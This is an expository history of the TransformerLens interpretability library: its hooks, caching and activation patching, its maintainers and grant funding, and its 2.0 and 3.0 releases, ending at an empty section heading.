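# TransformerLens: from Neel Nanda's EasyTransformer to a community-maintained interpretability library

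## What the library does and why Neel Nanda wrote it

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library that researchers use to record the numbers a language model computes while making a prediction, and to change some of those numbers and see how the prediction changes. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote it in 2022 under the name EasyTransformer. Other people now maintain it.

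A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has twelve layers and uses 768 numbers per token. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a second component, the MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the token's numbers, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

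A model's weights are numbers that stay the same for every input once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each text. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out, from a trained model's weights and activations, which algorithms the model has learned. In an early 2023 conversation with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Nanda compared it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. The compiled file runs, but nobody can read it. Training likewise produces weights that do a task competently, but we aren't given an explanation of how they do it.

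### Poor open tools, and the example of Garcon

Nanda explained why he wrote the library in its README, an early version of which is still on the *TransformerLens* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. After leaving Anthropic to do independent research, he had become "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He found good free software for training and using models, such as Hugging Face and DeepSpeed, but very little for examining their internal workings.

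Part of the difficulty is technical. The developers note in the reference page for the library's main class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, that ordinary model code makes it fairly easy to extract weights and much harder to extract activations. Weights are stored in a file, but the program normally discards an activation as soon as the next step of the computation has used it, so a researcher has to capture it before then.

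The usual way to read or change a model's activations is with a hook, a function attached to a point in the model that can access the activation there as the model runs. PyTorch, the framework underneath most of this software, already had hooks in 2022. Nanda thought they were underrated and also "incredibly janky". They attach to whole layers and give access only to each layer's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers particularly want to see several things that an attention layer computes in between, such as how much each token draws on each earlier one.

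Anthropic had solved this for itself. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described an internal tool that runs a model on a server and lets a researcher connect to it from a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The researcher attaches a function to one of the model's named "probe points", and when the computation gets there, the function receives the array of numbers at that point. The model then continues with the original array unless the function returns a new one. The tool took about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended so heavily on Anthropic's own model code and machines that outsiders could copy only the idea.

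Nanda openly copied Garcon, and credited Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, who built it, for the core features and for showing him what good infrastructure does for exploratory research. That lesson may have mattered more than the features. Elhage and colleagues judged Garcon partly by how long a researcher waits for the first graph of a new experiment. They took this measure, "time to first plot", from programmers of the Julia language. Nanda made the same concern the central design principle of his library. He wanted to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play".

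That can sound like a matter of taste, but I would not be the only reader to see a practical argument in it.

A researcher exploring a model does not know in advance which of its thousands of activations matter. Most guesses turn out wrong, so progress depends on how quickly the researcher can test them.

Anthropic needed Garcon because its largest models did not fit on one computer, whereas Nanda was writing for people outside the big laboratories. He argued in the README that many important open problems needed only a small model and a notebook on Colab, Google's free online service. This difference in model size affected at least one design choice. Elhage and colleagues had decided against saving every activation automatically because a large model would produce an enormous amount of data. GPT-2 small produces a manageable amount, and saving every activation became the first operation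 Nanda taught new users.

### Loading, caching and hooking

Nanda's tutorial, the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, goes through the basic operations in order. It uses HookedTransformer, the library's original model class. The notebook's calls still work, but the current TransformerLens README marks the loading call as deprecated and points new users to a later class, TransformerBridge.

Loading a model takes one line, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")`. The library fetches the published weights of GPT-2 small and puts them into Nanda's implementation of a transformer, which has a hook point at every activation. The demo lists more than 40 models that load this way.

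The next call, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on a text and returns the logits and a cache of activations stored under fixed names. In the demo, Nanda feeds in a sentence of 33 tokens and looks up `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, the attention pattern of the first layer (Python counts from zero). The result is a 12 by 33 by 33 array, with one grid for each of the layer's twelve heads, showing how much weight each token gives every other token. Half of each grid is empty because tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones. On bigger models or longer texts, a full cache can exhaust the computer's memory, so the user can request particular activations by name and stop the run at an early layer.

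Caching only reads activations, so to change one, the user writes a hook function and passes it to `run_with_hooks` with the activation's name. The model runs as usual up to that point, applies the function to the activation, and continues with whatever the function returns, which can be anything of the right shape. Nanda's first example switches off one attention head in the first layer by setting its values to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each next token, rose from 3.999 to 5.453.

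So the head was useful on that sentence, but the size of the jump is hard to interpret. Zeroing a component also gives later layers an input unlike those in training, which may cause some of the damage. StefanHex, who wrote an early tutorial for the library on the forum LessWrong, rarely used the method because it can "mess up your model and produce weird results".

A hook can also read activations without changing them. Nanda uses one to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in an article, an induction head at the next "Michael" attends to the earlier "Jordan". He generates 50 random tokens, repeats them, and uses a hook to measure how strongly each head attends to the token 49 positions back, which is the one that followed the current token's first appearance. The hook keeps only one score per head, which takes far less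 memory than a full cache.

Hooks stay attached to the model until something removes them, so a forgotten hook can corrupt later experiments without the user noticing. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks at the end of the run, but in early versions an error during the run could leave them in place. A contributor fixed this in version 1.1.0, according to the release notes reproduced on Safety's *Transformer-lens* page.

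### Activation patching, worked through

Zeroing a head shows that it matters to a prediction, but not what information it carries. Activation patching, which the demo credits to Kevin Meng and David Bau, comes closer to showing what the head carries. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail.

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the natural next word is "Anna". The corrupted prompt changes the giver to Anna, so it reads "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", and the natural next word becomes "Tom". The measure is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom" at the end of the prompt. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

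1. Run the clean prompt with `run_with_cache`. The logit difference is 3, which makes "Anna" about twenty times as probable as "Tom" (e³ ≈ 20). The cache now holds every activation from this run.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The difference is −3, and the odds are reversed.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with a hook at one place, say the residual stream at the start of layer 6, at the position of the giver's name after the comma, the only word that differs between the two prompts. The hook overwrites the activation there with the one saved from the clean run. Everything else still comes from the corrupted prompt.
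4. Read off the new difference. It is 1.5, so the model now favours "Anna" again, though less strongly than on the clean prompt.

The share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovered is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%.

A result of 0% would mean that the patch changed nothing, and 100% that it fully restored the clean answer. Values can also fall outside that range. The same information passes through one layer after another, and patching it at any of several points may recover nearly all of the behaviour. A result of 75% at one location therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the model contributes only the other 25%.

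Nanda's demo does this for every layer and every token position, with a similar sentence about John and Mary. The measured differences were 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name, the third name in the sentence, mattered, as expected, because that is the only token that differs between the two prompts. The information stayed there until heads in layers 7 and 8 moved it to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to choose a name. The code for the whole search is two nested loops around a short hook function, which illustrates what Nanda meant by a small gap between idea and result.

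### One implementation for many models

GPT-style models are very similar but differ in details such as how they represent word order. Nanda wrote a single transformer implementation with settings for these differences and converted each model's weights to fit it, rather than adding hooks to each model's existing code.

Nanda wrote in the early README that analysis code written for one model would work on another once the user changed the name in the loading call. The patching loop above needs no rewriting for a different model, because the residual stream at the start of layer 6 has the same name and layout in every model. The "significant downside" he described was that the implementation became difficult to read, since code that covers many variants is full of branches that any one model never uses. For people who wanted to learn from the code, he wrote a separate, minimal version of GPT-2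 with the same internal names and recommended starting there.

This looks like the right trade for a library meant for quick exploration, because most users would run the implementation far more often than they read it, and comparing models is a large part of the work. The README did not mention the effort of fitting each new kind of model into the shared code. The TransformerLens 3 migration guide later gave that effort as a reason for the redesign.

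### From EasyTransformer to TransformerLens

Nanda's repository was created on 26 August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index that copies records from GitHub, though some of the code may be older. The *transformer-lens* page on piwheels dates the first PyPI release, version 0.2.0, to 25 December 2022 and version 1.0.0 to 16 January 2023. According to its release note, version 1.0.0 got that number because of the library "being fairly stable".

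The library had its new name by the December release, whose README describes TransformerLens as "formerly known as EasyTransformer". Nanda gave no reason for the change there. The original name may have come from easy_garcon, Anthropic's simplified wrapper for Garcon, but this is a guess.

The README also warned of "some breaking changes" since the renaming, without listing them. One was presumably that users now had to import `transformer_lens`, so older scripts that imported `easy_transformer` would fail. Anyone with such scripts could install the old code from GitHub by adding `@v1` to the installation command. This label refers to the last EasyTransformer code, not to TransformerLens 1.0.0, which did not exist when Nanda first published the instruction. He left the note unchanged in the README for PyPI's *TransformerLens* 1.0.0 release, where readers could more easily confuse the two.

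### Early papers and teaching

Researchers were building on the library before it was renamed TransformerLens. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used it for *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small identifies who receives the object in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They worked in their own copy of EasyTransformer and published it on GitHub as *Easy-Transformer*, describing it in the README as a "one-time code drop". They referred readers to TransformerLens for new work, and a demo there repeats several of their experiments.

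Nanda also used the library in his own research. The project's gallery of research opens with *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and others. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, abruptly, learns the general rule. Nanda and his co-authors reverse engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and found that it used trigonometric functions. Nanda told Filan that once they understood the finished network, what had happened during training "just fell out".

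Nanda is an author of five of the eight research works in the gallery, so it is weaker evidence of wide adoption than the record of contributions. Version 1.1.0, released in February 2023 with ready-made functions for activation patching, included the first contributions of six people.

One of the six was Callum McDougall, who went on to write the interpretability tutorials for ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research. He used TransformerLens for the exercises, in which students build GPT-2 from scratch, look for induction heads and then replicate the work of Wang and colleagues. Many students therefore learned interpretability and the library's names and function calls at the same time.

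## Who maintained the library and who paid for it

Four people have led the maintenance of TransformerLens. Nanda and his successor, Joseph Bloom, were interpretability researchers who used the library in their own work. Bryce Meyer, who took over in April 2024, and Jonah Larson, who followed in February 2026, are software engineers. Their known funding consists of a series of short grants and donations, and Bloom's were for research rather than the library.

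### Bloom, a researcher with grants for other work

Bloom used TransformerLens before he became its maintainer. He had trained at ARENA, and in early 2023 he was studying decision transformers, which learn to choose actions in a game instead of words in a text. His code used TransformerLens to look at their activations. The README for version 1.6.1 on PyPI lists that code among the user-contributed examples and lists Bloom as the library's maintainer.

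The exact date of this handover is unclear, as is Nanda's reason for it. Version 1.0.0, in January 2023, was still Nanda's work, and by 2025 he wrote that he hadn't "been involved for a while". Bloom called himself "one of two current maintainers" in *joseph bloom*, his profile on the charitable fundraising site Manifund, but did not name the other.

None of Bloom's known funding was for maintenance. The first grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) listed it in *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants, as $50,000 for six months of research on decision transformers, awarded in February 2023. They praised Bloom's early results and did not mention TransformerLens. Donors on Manifund then gave him $51,400 for a project called "Independent AI Safety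 Research", including $25,000 each from two donors. Lightspeed, another funder, provided a further six months of funding.

Bloom asked his two main donors whether they would mind him switching to sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into features people can often interpret. His progress report to them covers his experiments, his disappointments and the cost of computing, but not the upkeep of the library. His research funders probably paid for some of that upkeep without having decided to.

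An advantage of this arrangement is that a maintainer who runs experiments with the library every day will notice many of its faults and know what researchers want. But the funders expect research, so that comes first and the library gets whatever time is left. When Meyer arrived, many changes proposed by contributors had been waiting a long time for a reply.

The Long-Term Future Fund funded Bloom, but Thomas Larsen, who assessed his application, encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations because he thought people generally got more done there than on their own. The jobs were competitive, and Larsen thought it likely that none of the organisations would hire him. Bloom is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Joseph Bloom*, his page on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

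### Meyer, an engineer with an outsider's view

At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer whether he would like to become primary maintainer, the person chiefly responsible for reviewing changes, fixing bugs and publishing releases. Meyer began part-time within days. *TransformerLens 2.0*, the announcement Meyer wrote after about a month in the role, does not explain why Bloom wanted a successor. Bloom had recently been training sparse autoencoders at MATS under Nanda's supervision and had written a separate library for that work, so he presumably had less time for TransformerLens.

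Meyer had worked as a software engineer for nearly 15 years, on work ranging from the software inside devices to API design, which means choosing the functions and names a library offers programmers. He had become seriously involved in AI safety only in the previous nine months. He told users that he was not a researcher and that this gave him "a bit of an outsider's perspective".

Nanda wrote in the README that part of his aim was to make "my experience of doing research easier and more fun", and that he hoped other people would benefit too. He could judge a new feature by whether it helped with his own experiments. Meyer couldn't do that, so in his first weeks he spoke to around a dozen users and invited anyone else, from absolute beginners to experts, to book a call. One of the most common complaints he heard was that the library did not support the model somebody wanted to study.

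As an engineer, Meyer also wanted to make the library approachable for more people and the code easier to manage as new models kept appearing. Much of his announcement concerns tests, release rules and file organisation, work that rarely earns a researcher a publication. But under Bloom the project already had automated tests and checked the formatting of every proposed change.

Around this time, the repository moved from Nanda's personal GitHub account to an organisation account called TransformerLensOrg. The citation in the version 1.6.1 README still pointed to Nanda's account, but the move had happened by 22 May 2024, when Ecosyste.ms last updated its record of TransformerLens. That month, the organisation's GitHub page showed one repository and no public members. Several people can own an organisation account, so control of the repository no longer had to rest with Nanda, who had stopped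 working on it.

As of June 2026, the developers ask researchers in the PyPI README to cite Nanda and Bloom, with the year 2022. They have updated the address in the citation since version 1.6.1, but the names are the same, and neither Meyer nor Larson has been added. The two engineers may not mind, since citations matter more to researchers, who need them for jobs and grants. But anyone who knows the library only from the reference lists of papers will not see the names of the people who have run it since April 2024.

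### A stipend and an appeal

Meyer wrote in his announcement that he hoped to work on TransformerLens full-time for at least the next year. The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly gave him a year-long stipend of $90,000 in April 2024. That figure is less certain than Bloom's $50,000 because *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the fund's next report, covers grants only up to 31 March. Meyer was still describing full-time work as a hope about a month after he started, so the decision may have come somewhat later than the reported date.

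Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund was asking more of applicants in mechanistic interpretability at the time because other funders and employers now supported the field better than before. They described the increase in the fund's requirements as mild to moderate.

Their report also shows how hard it can be for a grantmaker to judge infrastructure. The fund had given $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds and maintains websites for people working on AI safety. The manager who investigated the application strongly favoured it, but two others who looked at it closely doubted that it was good enough, so the managers had to vote. One of them, Oliver Habryka, argued that good infrastructure work often consists of "illegible and diffuse support", by which he meant help that benefits many people but is hard to trace to particular results.

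Fixing a bug in a library may save a hundred researchers an afternoon each, but none of them will tell the maintainer's funders. Funding TransformerLens is at least easier to justify than funding most infrastructure, because its users publish papers that name it.

These stipends also have drawbacks for recipients. In an appendix to the fund's 2023 report, Caleb Parikh explained that managers commonly aimed to pay about 70% of what a grantee could earn in industry. The fund did not provide health insurance or an office, and he acknowledged that a stipend was often less secure than a job.

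A year's stipend that began in spring 2024 would have run out in spring 2025. In 2025 Meyer appealed for money on Manifund, where Bloom had raised money for his research. Meyer asked for $10,000 to pay himself for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing to the library for about a year. Both would work on the redesign that became version 3.0. If donors met the full goal of $30,000, Meyer expected to manage the library for the rest of the year.

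These are small sums for a software engineer with his experience. The $10,000 comes to $5,000 a month, compared with $7,500 a month from the reported stipend, though he may have planned to work different hours.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and he funded the work for two months. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and several of his own projects would benefit from the redesign. He added that he would not gain financially and that the benefit to his projects was a side effect of helping the whole field. The conflict seems mild, but it means that one of the appeal's first backers was the library's creator, who already believed in it, rather than a funder who had weighed it against other projects. Although Nanda had stopped working on the code, the library still depended on him to some extent.

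Other supporters gave their reasons in the comments. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta and from AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He called Meyer "the best possible owner" for the library. Callum McDougall, who had built ARENA's exercises around TransformerLens, said it had been invaluable to the course and called keeping such a library running smoothly "a neglected and difficult task".

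These comments are advocacy, since Ali was urging people to donate and McDougall would have had to rewrite a lot of teaching material if the library had fallen into disrepair.

Ali did not explain how he arrived at the figure of 500. A count of public repositories can include abandoned experiments and students' coursework, and it misses private code. The figure is decent evidence that many people had built something on the library. A donor could infer much less from it about how many of them would have been stuck without a maintainer, since code that already works can often keep using an old version.

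Meyer later posted an update on the appeal's page: "Full time development has been funded through the end of the year!" He did not say whether the money came from the appeal, a separate funder, or both.

### Larson, and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Larson had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in a previous job, and heard about TransformerLens from him. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the release announcement of 17 April, Larson (2026) described himself as a software engineer with a decade of experience in enterprise software. He followed Meyer's work on the redesign from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn, and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed "to take a step back".

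This handover was more gradual than the one in 2024. Larson had some months to learn the code before he became responsible for it, and Meyer kept helping him while he finished version 3.0. Larson gave Meyer much of the credit for the release. The June 2026 README lists both men as maintainers at the top, although its credits section still lists only Meyer.

Larson, also an engineer, kept asking users what they needed, as Meyer had. He offered calls to anyone with a problem or an idea, and planned a survey that would stay open indefinitely. Meyer had found Larson, his successor, among his former colleagues, and Bloom had found Meyer in conversation. Recruiting this way can quickly fill a job that offers little security, but it depends on the outgoing maintainer happening to know somebody suitable.

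The last funding that Meyer reported was due to end in December 2025, and Larson took over two months later. Meyer may have stepped back because the money ran out, but Larson did not give the reason. He also did not say whether anyone was paying him.

In 2026, the grantmaking organisation EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had reportedly supported Meyer's first year. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In its notice, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, EA Funds directs visitors to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund started with about $1 million and was still looking for donors when EA Funds announced it.

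A year's pay for a maintainer would be within the new fund's usual range, since it expects most grants to be below $150,000. TransformerLens fits the fund's purpose less well. EA Funds wants to support early-stage work, chiefly by helping people start something new, and expects larger institutions to fund established organisations. At four years old, TransformerLens is hardly early-stage, but it also isn't the kind of established organisation that those institutions usually fund.

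Larson could apply for money to build a new feature, because the fund considers new projects from existing groups. He would find it harder to describe a year of reviewing other people's code and fixing bugs as a new project. Still, anyone can apply, and EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to ideas it would not have known to ask for.

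## Version 2.0: clearing the backlog and promising stability

When Meyer took over in April 2024, contributors were submitting pull requests (proposed changes) to TransformerLens faster than anyone answered them. One pull request, which added an option to save activations for only part of a text, came out in version 1.16.0 on 28 April. It must have been open for at least three months, because GitHub numbers pull requests in the order they are opened and, going by the project's release notes and the dates on piwheels, this one has a lower number than one released on 23 January. The issue tracker was also full of bug reports and feature requests that nobody had dealt with.

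The documentation, meanwhile, was ahead of the released software. The project rebuilt it whenever the main copy of the code changed, but pip, the program that installs Python packages, gave users the latest release, which could be a month or two older. Meyer found that the documentation had repeatedly described features that pip users did not have yet. The delay could also affect people waiting for support for a new model. On the Alignment Forum page *All of magnetoid's Comments + Replies*, magnetoid wanted to replicate results on Llama 3, which TransformerLens did not seem to support. Nanda answered that support had just gone into a release, probably 1.16.0, and that magnetoid could otherwise use the code on GitHub.

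Updates within 1.x could also break code that already worked. In version 1.2.2, for example, the developers stopped the cache from moving activations between devices, such as a graphics card and the main processor, unless the user asked. Anyone who relied on the old behaviour had to change their code, although only the last digit of the version number had gone up. Meyer found a handful of other breaks while getting the project's older demos to run on recent versions. He set one demo, on a faster approximation to activation patching, to install version 1.1.1 from February 2023 instead.

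### The first month

Meyer reported that by the end of his first month, he and the contributors had dealt with every open pull request. They had merged around 30 of them, from around 20 people, into the code. He did not say how many he had turned down.

Most of that work is in version 1.16.0. Its release notes list 27 changes by 15 people, ten of them contributing for the first time. Meyer made eight of the changes, mostly repairs to demos. The others included support for Llama 3 and Mixtral, a bug fix described in the notes as "very helpful", and the option that had been pending since January.

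In conversations with users that spring, Meyer also learned that many were unsure how to add a model to the library. Clearing the backlog did little to help them, or to reduce the risk that the next update would break someone's notebook.

### Semantic versioning and the renamed key

Meyer released version 2.0 mainly to start following semantic versioning, a rule for what each part of a version number means. A release that only fixes bugs raises the last number, as from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1. A release that adds something raises the middle one. If the developers remove anything that users' code can refer to, they have to raise the first number, which makes the release a new major version. For TransformerLens, this covers classes, functions, their parameters and the data they return, including keys, the names a program uses to look up stored values.

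Meyer illustrated the rule with a renamed key but did not say which one. A later change to the library provides an example. Suppose a researcher's notebook uses `cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"]` to fetch the residual stream at the start of the first layer, and a maintainer decides that `blocks.0.hook_in` would be a better name.

If the maintainer replaces an activation's old name, the cache still holds the same numbers, but a notebook that uses the old name stops with an error. The researcher then has to find out whether the activation was removed, moved or renamed. A wrong guess may be worse than the error, because the residual stream at the end of the layer has the same shape. A researcher who picks it by mistake will get a notebook that runs but gives a different result.

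Under Meyer's rule, the maintainer adds the new key and keeps the old one as an alias, so both lines of code return the same array. The maintainer also tells users in the release notes that the old key is deprecated, meaning that it still works but will be removed in a later major version. The TransformerLens 3 migration guide shows that the developers handled this rename that way. Aliases take work to maintain, and Larson has named them as a candidate for removal in version 4.0.

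This matters especially for published research, because the person running a paper's notebook often didn't write it. A student replicating a result from 2023 may not know what the missing key referred to, and the author may no longer be working on the project. If the notebook records which version it used, the student can install that one, as Meyer did for the old demo. But version 1.1.1 cannot load Llama 3, so a student who wants to test whether the finding also holds there has to upgrade. Compatible updates make that test much easier to run.

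Meyer promised that code written for 2.0 would run on every later 2.x release. He left the breaks in 1.x unrepaired, so code written for 1.0 might still need changes. He didn't know how many breaks there were and thought looking for them would be a poor use of time. His decision did not help the people who had written the earliest notebooks, but searching through more than a year of releases would have delayed everything else.

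A library can follow semantic versioning and still break users' code every month, as long as its major version number goes up each time. SAELens, Bloom's library for sparse autoencoders, went from version 1.0.0 to 5.0.0 in seven months of 2024, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. SAELens' change log, *Sae-lens*, lists the renaming of some batch-size settings as a breaking change in version 2.0.0. Meyer would have kept the old names as aliases. He expected deprecations to be rare, and the next major version of TransformerLens came out almost two years after 2.0.

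### Branches, tests and an overgrown file

To keep the documentation in step with releases, Meyer set up a branch, or parallel copy of the code, called `dev`, where most pull requests now went. The project built its documentation from the main branch, which changed only when a release was ready or a bug needed an immediate fix. Larson was still using this arrangement in April 2026.

Contributors had divided the tests into unit and acceptance tests in version 1.2.1, in March 2023, but many of the unit tests still checked several things together. If a test downloads GPT-2, converts its weights and checks the model's output, for example, a failure could come from the download, the conversion or the calculation. A proper unit test runs one function alone, with stand-ins for everything outside it. Meyer moved the broader tests into a group called integration tests. When all the unit tests pass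 and an integration test fails, a contributor can rule out many possible causes and look first at how the parts work together, or at any outside resource the test uses.

That only helps where unit tests exist, and Meyer acknowledged that quite a few parts of the code had no tests. He invited newcomers to start by writing some. The developers reported better coverage in version 2.0.1, a week after 2.0.0.

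The biggest change to the code itself was splitting up `components.py`, which held the building blocks of HookedTransformer, such as the attention layer and the MLP. The file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and 18 classes, and because each class had to come after the ones it depended on, it was hard to find a particular class. Meyer moved each class into its own file in a folder called `components`. The folder offered the same classes under the same name, so existing code that imported the MLP class from `transformer_lens.components` still worked. Like the alias for a renamed key, this let contributors tidy the library without users having to change their code.

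### A month-old feature moves to SAELens

The developers also removed HookedSAETransformer, a class for inserting sparse autoencoders into a HookedTransformer, in version 2.0.0 on 30 May 2024. It had first appeared in version 1.17.0, on 30 April. Researchers could use it to see which features the autoencoder found in the model's activations, and to change those features as the model ran. The developers directed users to SAELens instead.

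The class remained available because SAELens's developers had already moved it into their own library in a major release, apparently version 3.0.0, which came out two days before TransformerLens 2.0.

Meyer described the removal as a last-minute decision and did not explain it, but there is a good case for it. The *SAELens* README (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) describes a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, whereas TransformerLens is for examining models by whatever method the researcher prefers. Sparse autoencoders were also changing quickly. By July, the class in SAELens had gained an option to add back the part of an activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. If the class had stayed in TransformerLens, Meyer would have been promising to keep its interface compatible throughout 2.x. If he had waited even a week after 2.0 to remove it, his own rule would have required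 him to keep it until 3.0.

The drawback was that researchers who worked with sparse autoencoders now depended on two libraries, one of which changed much faster than the other. The libraries also remained linked, because the SAELens class is built on HookedTransformer. In version 2.7.1, Callum McDougall had to correct TransformerLens's loading function so that it declared the right model type when called through that class.

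### Did 2.x keep the promise?

Meyer and the contributors published more than 25 releases between version 2.0.0 and version 2.16.1, in June 2025, and any of them could have broken users' code. Version 2.4.1, from September 2024, is the best example of the stability Meyer had in mind, because users only had to upgrade to benefit from it. According to the release notes in TransformerLens' *Releases*, it cut the memory needed to load a model almost in half. Meyer had changed the loading code to reuse the dictionary that holds the weights, presumably instead of making a second copy.

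Version 2.3.0, released in July 2024, ended official support for Python 3.8. The developers expected the library to keep working there for a while, but warned that later releases might be unstable and advised anyone who needed 3.8 to stay on 2.3.0 or earlier. This didn't break the rule as Meyer wrote it, because no function was removed. But he had also told users they could upgrade all the way through 2.x without worrying about their code, and those still on Python 3.8 could no longer count on that.

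In November 2024, some users could not import the library. According to a report listed in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, the cause was a missing package called typeguard. Meyer added typeguard to the packages that pip installs with TransformerLens and released the fix as 2.9.1, three days after 2.9.0. The developers attributed the fault to a change in someone else's package. If so, a researcher who had pinned TransformerLens to version 2.3.0 could have run into the same error on a new computer. To be safe, a notebook's author has to record the version of every package the notebook uses.

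These problems were all visible, but a change in version 2.11.0, from December 2024, could alter results without raising an error. TransformerLens had been adding a special marker token to the start of texts for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. A contributor turned this off by default, as he had for the Bloom models in 2.9.0. The release notes present the Bloom change as one of several that brought models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face Transformers. But the same line of code now produced one fewer token, so a hook that changed the activation at position 5 would act on a different token.

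I would count that as a break, since Meyer's own definition covers the data that functions return. The developers could reply that the old default was a bug, and that keeping it for compatibility would have preserved wrong results. They took a similar view of version 2.2.0, which made models more accurate and they urged everyone to install immediately. A researcher trying to reproduce a published number exactly would still need the older version.

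The record on names and functions is much better. The changes listed up to version 2.15.1 do not appear to include any deliberate removal of a public function or parameter. The `move_model` parameter and the `cache_all` function, both already deprecated in May 2024, remained until 3.0, as Meyer had said they would. In late 2024 he proposed removing some redundant arguments and labelled the job both simple and a breaking change. The proposal was still open the following February.

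### What became of the roadmap

Meyer's announcement included the project's first official roadmap, with goals for the next month, three months and year. The first job was to sort the issue tracker and then keep issues and pull requests up to date. The sorting seems to have worked. Ecosyste.ms lists 23 issues from roughly the four months before February 2025. Twelve were still open, and all 12 had labels such as "complexity-moderate" or "needs-information". But pull requests had begun to pile up again. Thirteen from the same period were open, four of them for about three months or more. When Larson released 3.0, he made the remaining pull requests a priority for the following month.

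The three-month goals had mixed results. The reduction in loading memory came roughly on time. Meyer had also wanted to find memory leaks, where a program holds on to data it no longer needs, but at least one leak that a user reported in November 2024 was still unresolved in February. He had also planned a general way to process inputs in batches, but none appears in the release notes up to 2.15.1.

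Meyer promised tutorials for people adding models, and a small tool to compare a new model's logits with those from Hugging Face. One contributor supplied a comparison notebook in July 2024. Another wrote a fuller one for version 2.8.1 in late October, about two months after Meyer's target.

The hardest goal was to make the library support many more kinds of model, which Meyer hoped to achieve within a year. His announcement listed three possible designs, though he thought it very likely that none of them would be the right solution. The developers expected version 2.10.0, in December 2024, to be the last big 2.x update, but they published six more feature releases by June 2025. In April 2026, one of Meyer's three designs, a general wrapper around Hugging Face's own models, became the basis of version 3.0.

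## Version 3.0: wrapping models instead of rewriting them

When he announced version 3.0, Larson wrote that adding new models was the "biggest pain point" of versions 1 and 2. If a new model had a feature that HookedTransformer's settings didn't cover, someone had to rewrite that feature inside TransformerLens before anyone could study the model with the library.

This could take a long time. The issue list that Ecosyste.ms copied in February 2025 shows that a user asked for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, in late 2024, and that a contributor submitted code around the same time. The maintainers merged a finished version around March 2026, and their notes on the change are in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the repository from early September 2026. Contributors had first used the wrong kind of normalisation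 for one OLMo model, and then found that OLMo 2 normalises activations after the attention layer and the MLP instead of before them. Much of the remaining work was updating the code to match the library, which had changed in the meantime.

### Models that loaded but were slightly wrong

Rewriting a model also risks introducing small differences from the original. These are harder to notice than a missing model, because the new version still loads and produces fluent text even though a researcher's measurements on it are wrong.

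Version 2.3.0 added Google's Gemma 2 2B on 31 July 2024, and 13 days later Meyer released a correction to Gemma 2's attention scale. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, divides the scores by a fixed number and converts the results into percentages. If that number is too large, the head spreads its attention more evenly than it does in Google's model, and plots of its attention pattern are inaccurate.

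When the developers added Llama 3.1 to TransformerLens in version 2.8.0, their implementation had a fault in its rotary embeddings. These represent word order by rotating parts of each token's query and key, the vectors that attention compares. The angle depends on the token's position and on a constant called the base, which was wrong. With the wrong base, the error in the angle between two tokens grows with the distance between them, so a test on a short prompt may not reveal it. The developers corrected the base four days later in 2.8.1, and fixed Llama's rotary embeddings again in 2025, in version 2.15.1.

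Another report on Ecosyste.ms's list, from around November 2024, concerned the order of Gemma 2's layers. Some layers can attend to the whole text and others only to the last few thousand tokens, and a user suspected that TransformerLens had swapped the two kinds. Both orders give identical results on texts shorter than that limit. The issue was still open in February, labeled "implementation-inaccuracy".

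Some differences were in how the library prepared text. To process several texts at once, a program pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. TransformerLens put the filler on the right by default, while some Hugging Face models have it on the left. With right padding, a researcher who reads the last position of a padded text to get the model's next-word prediction will get a prediction made after the filler.

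### NNsight and nnterp

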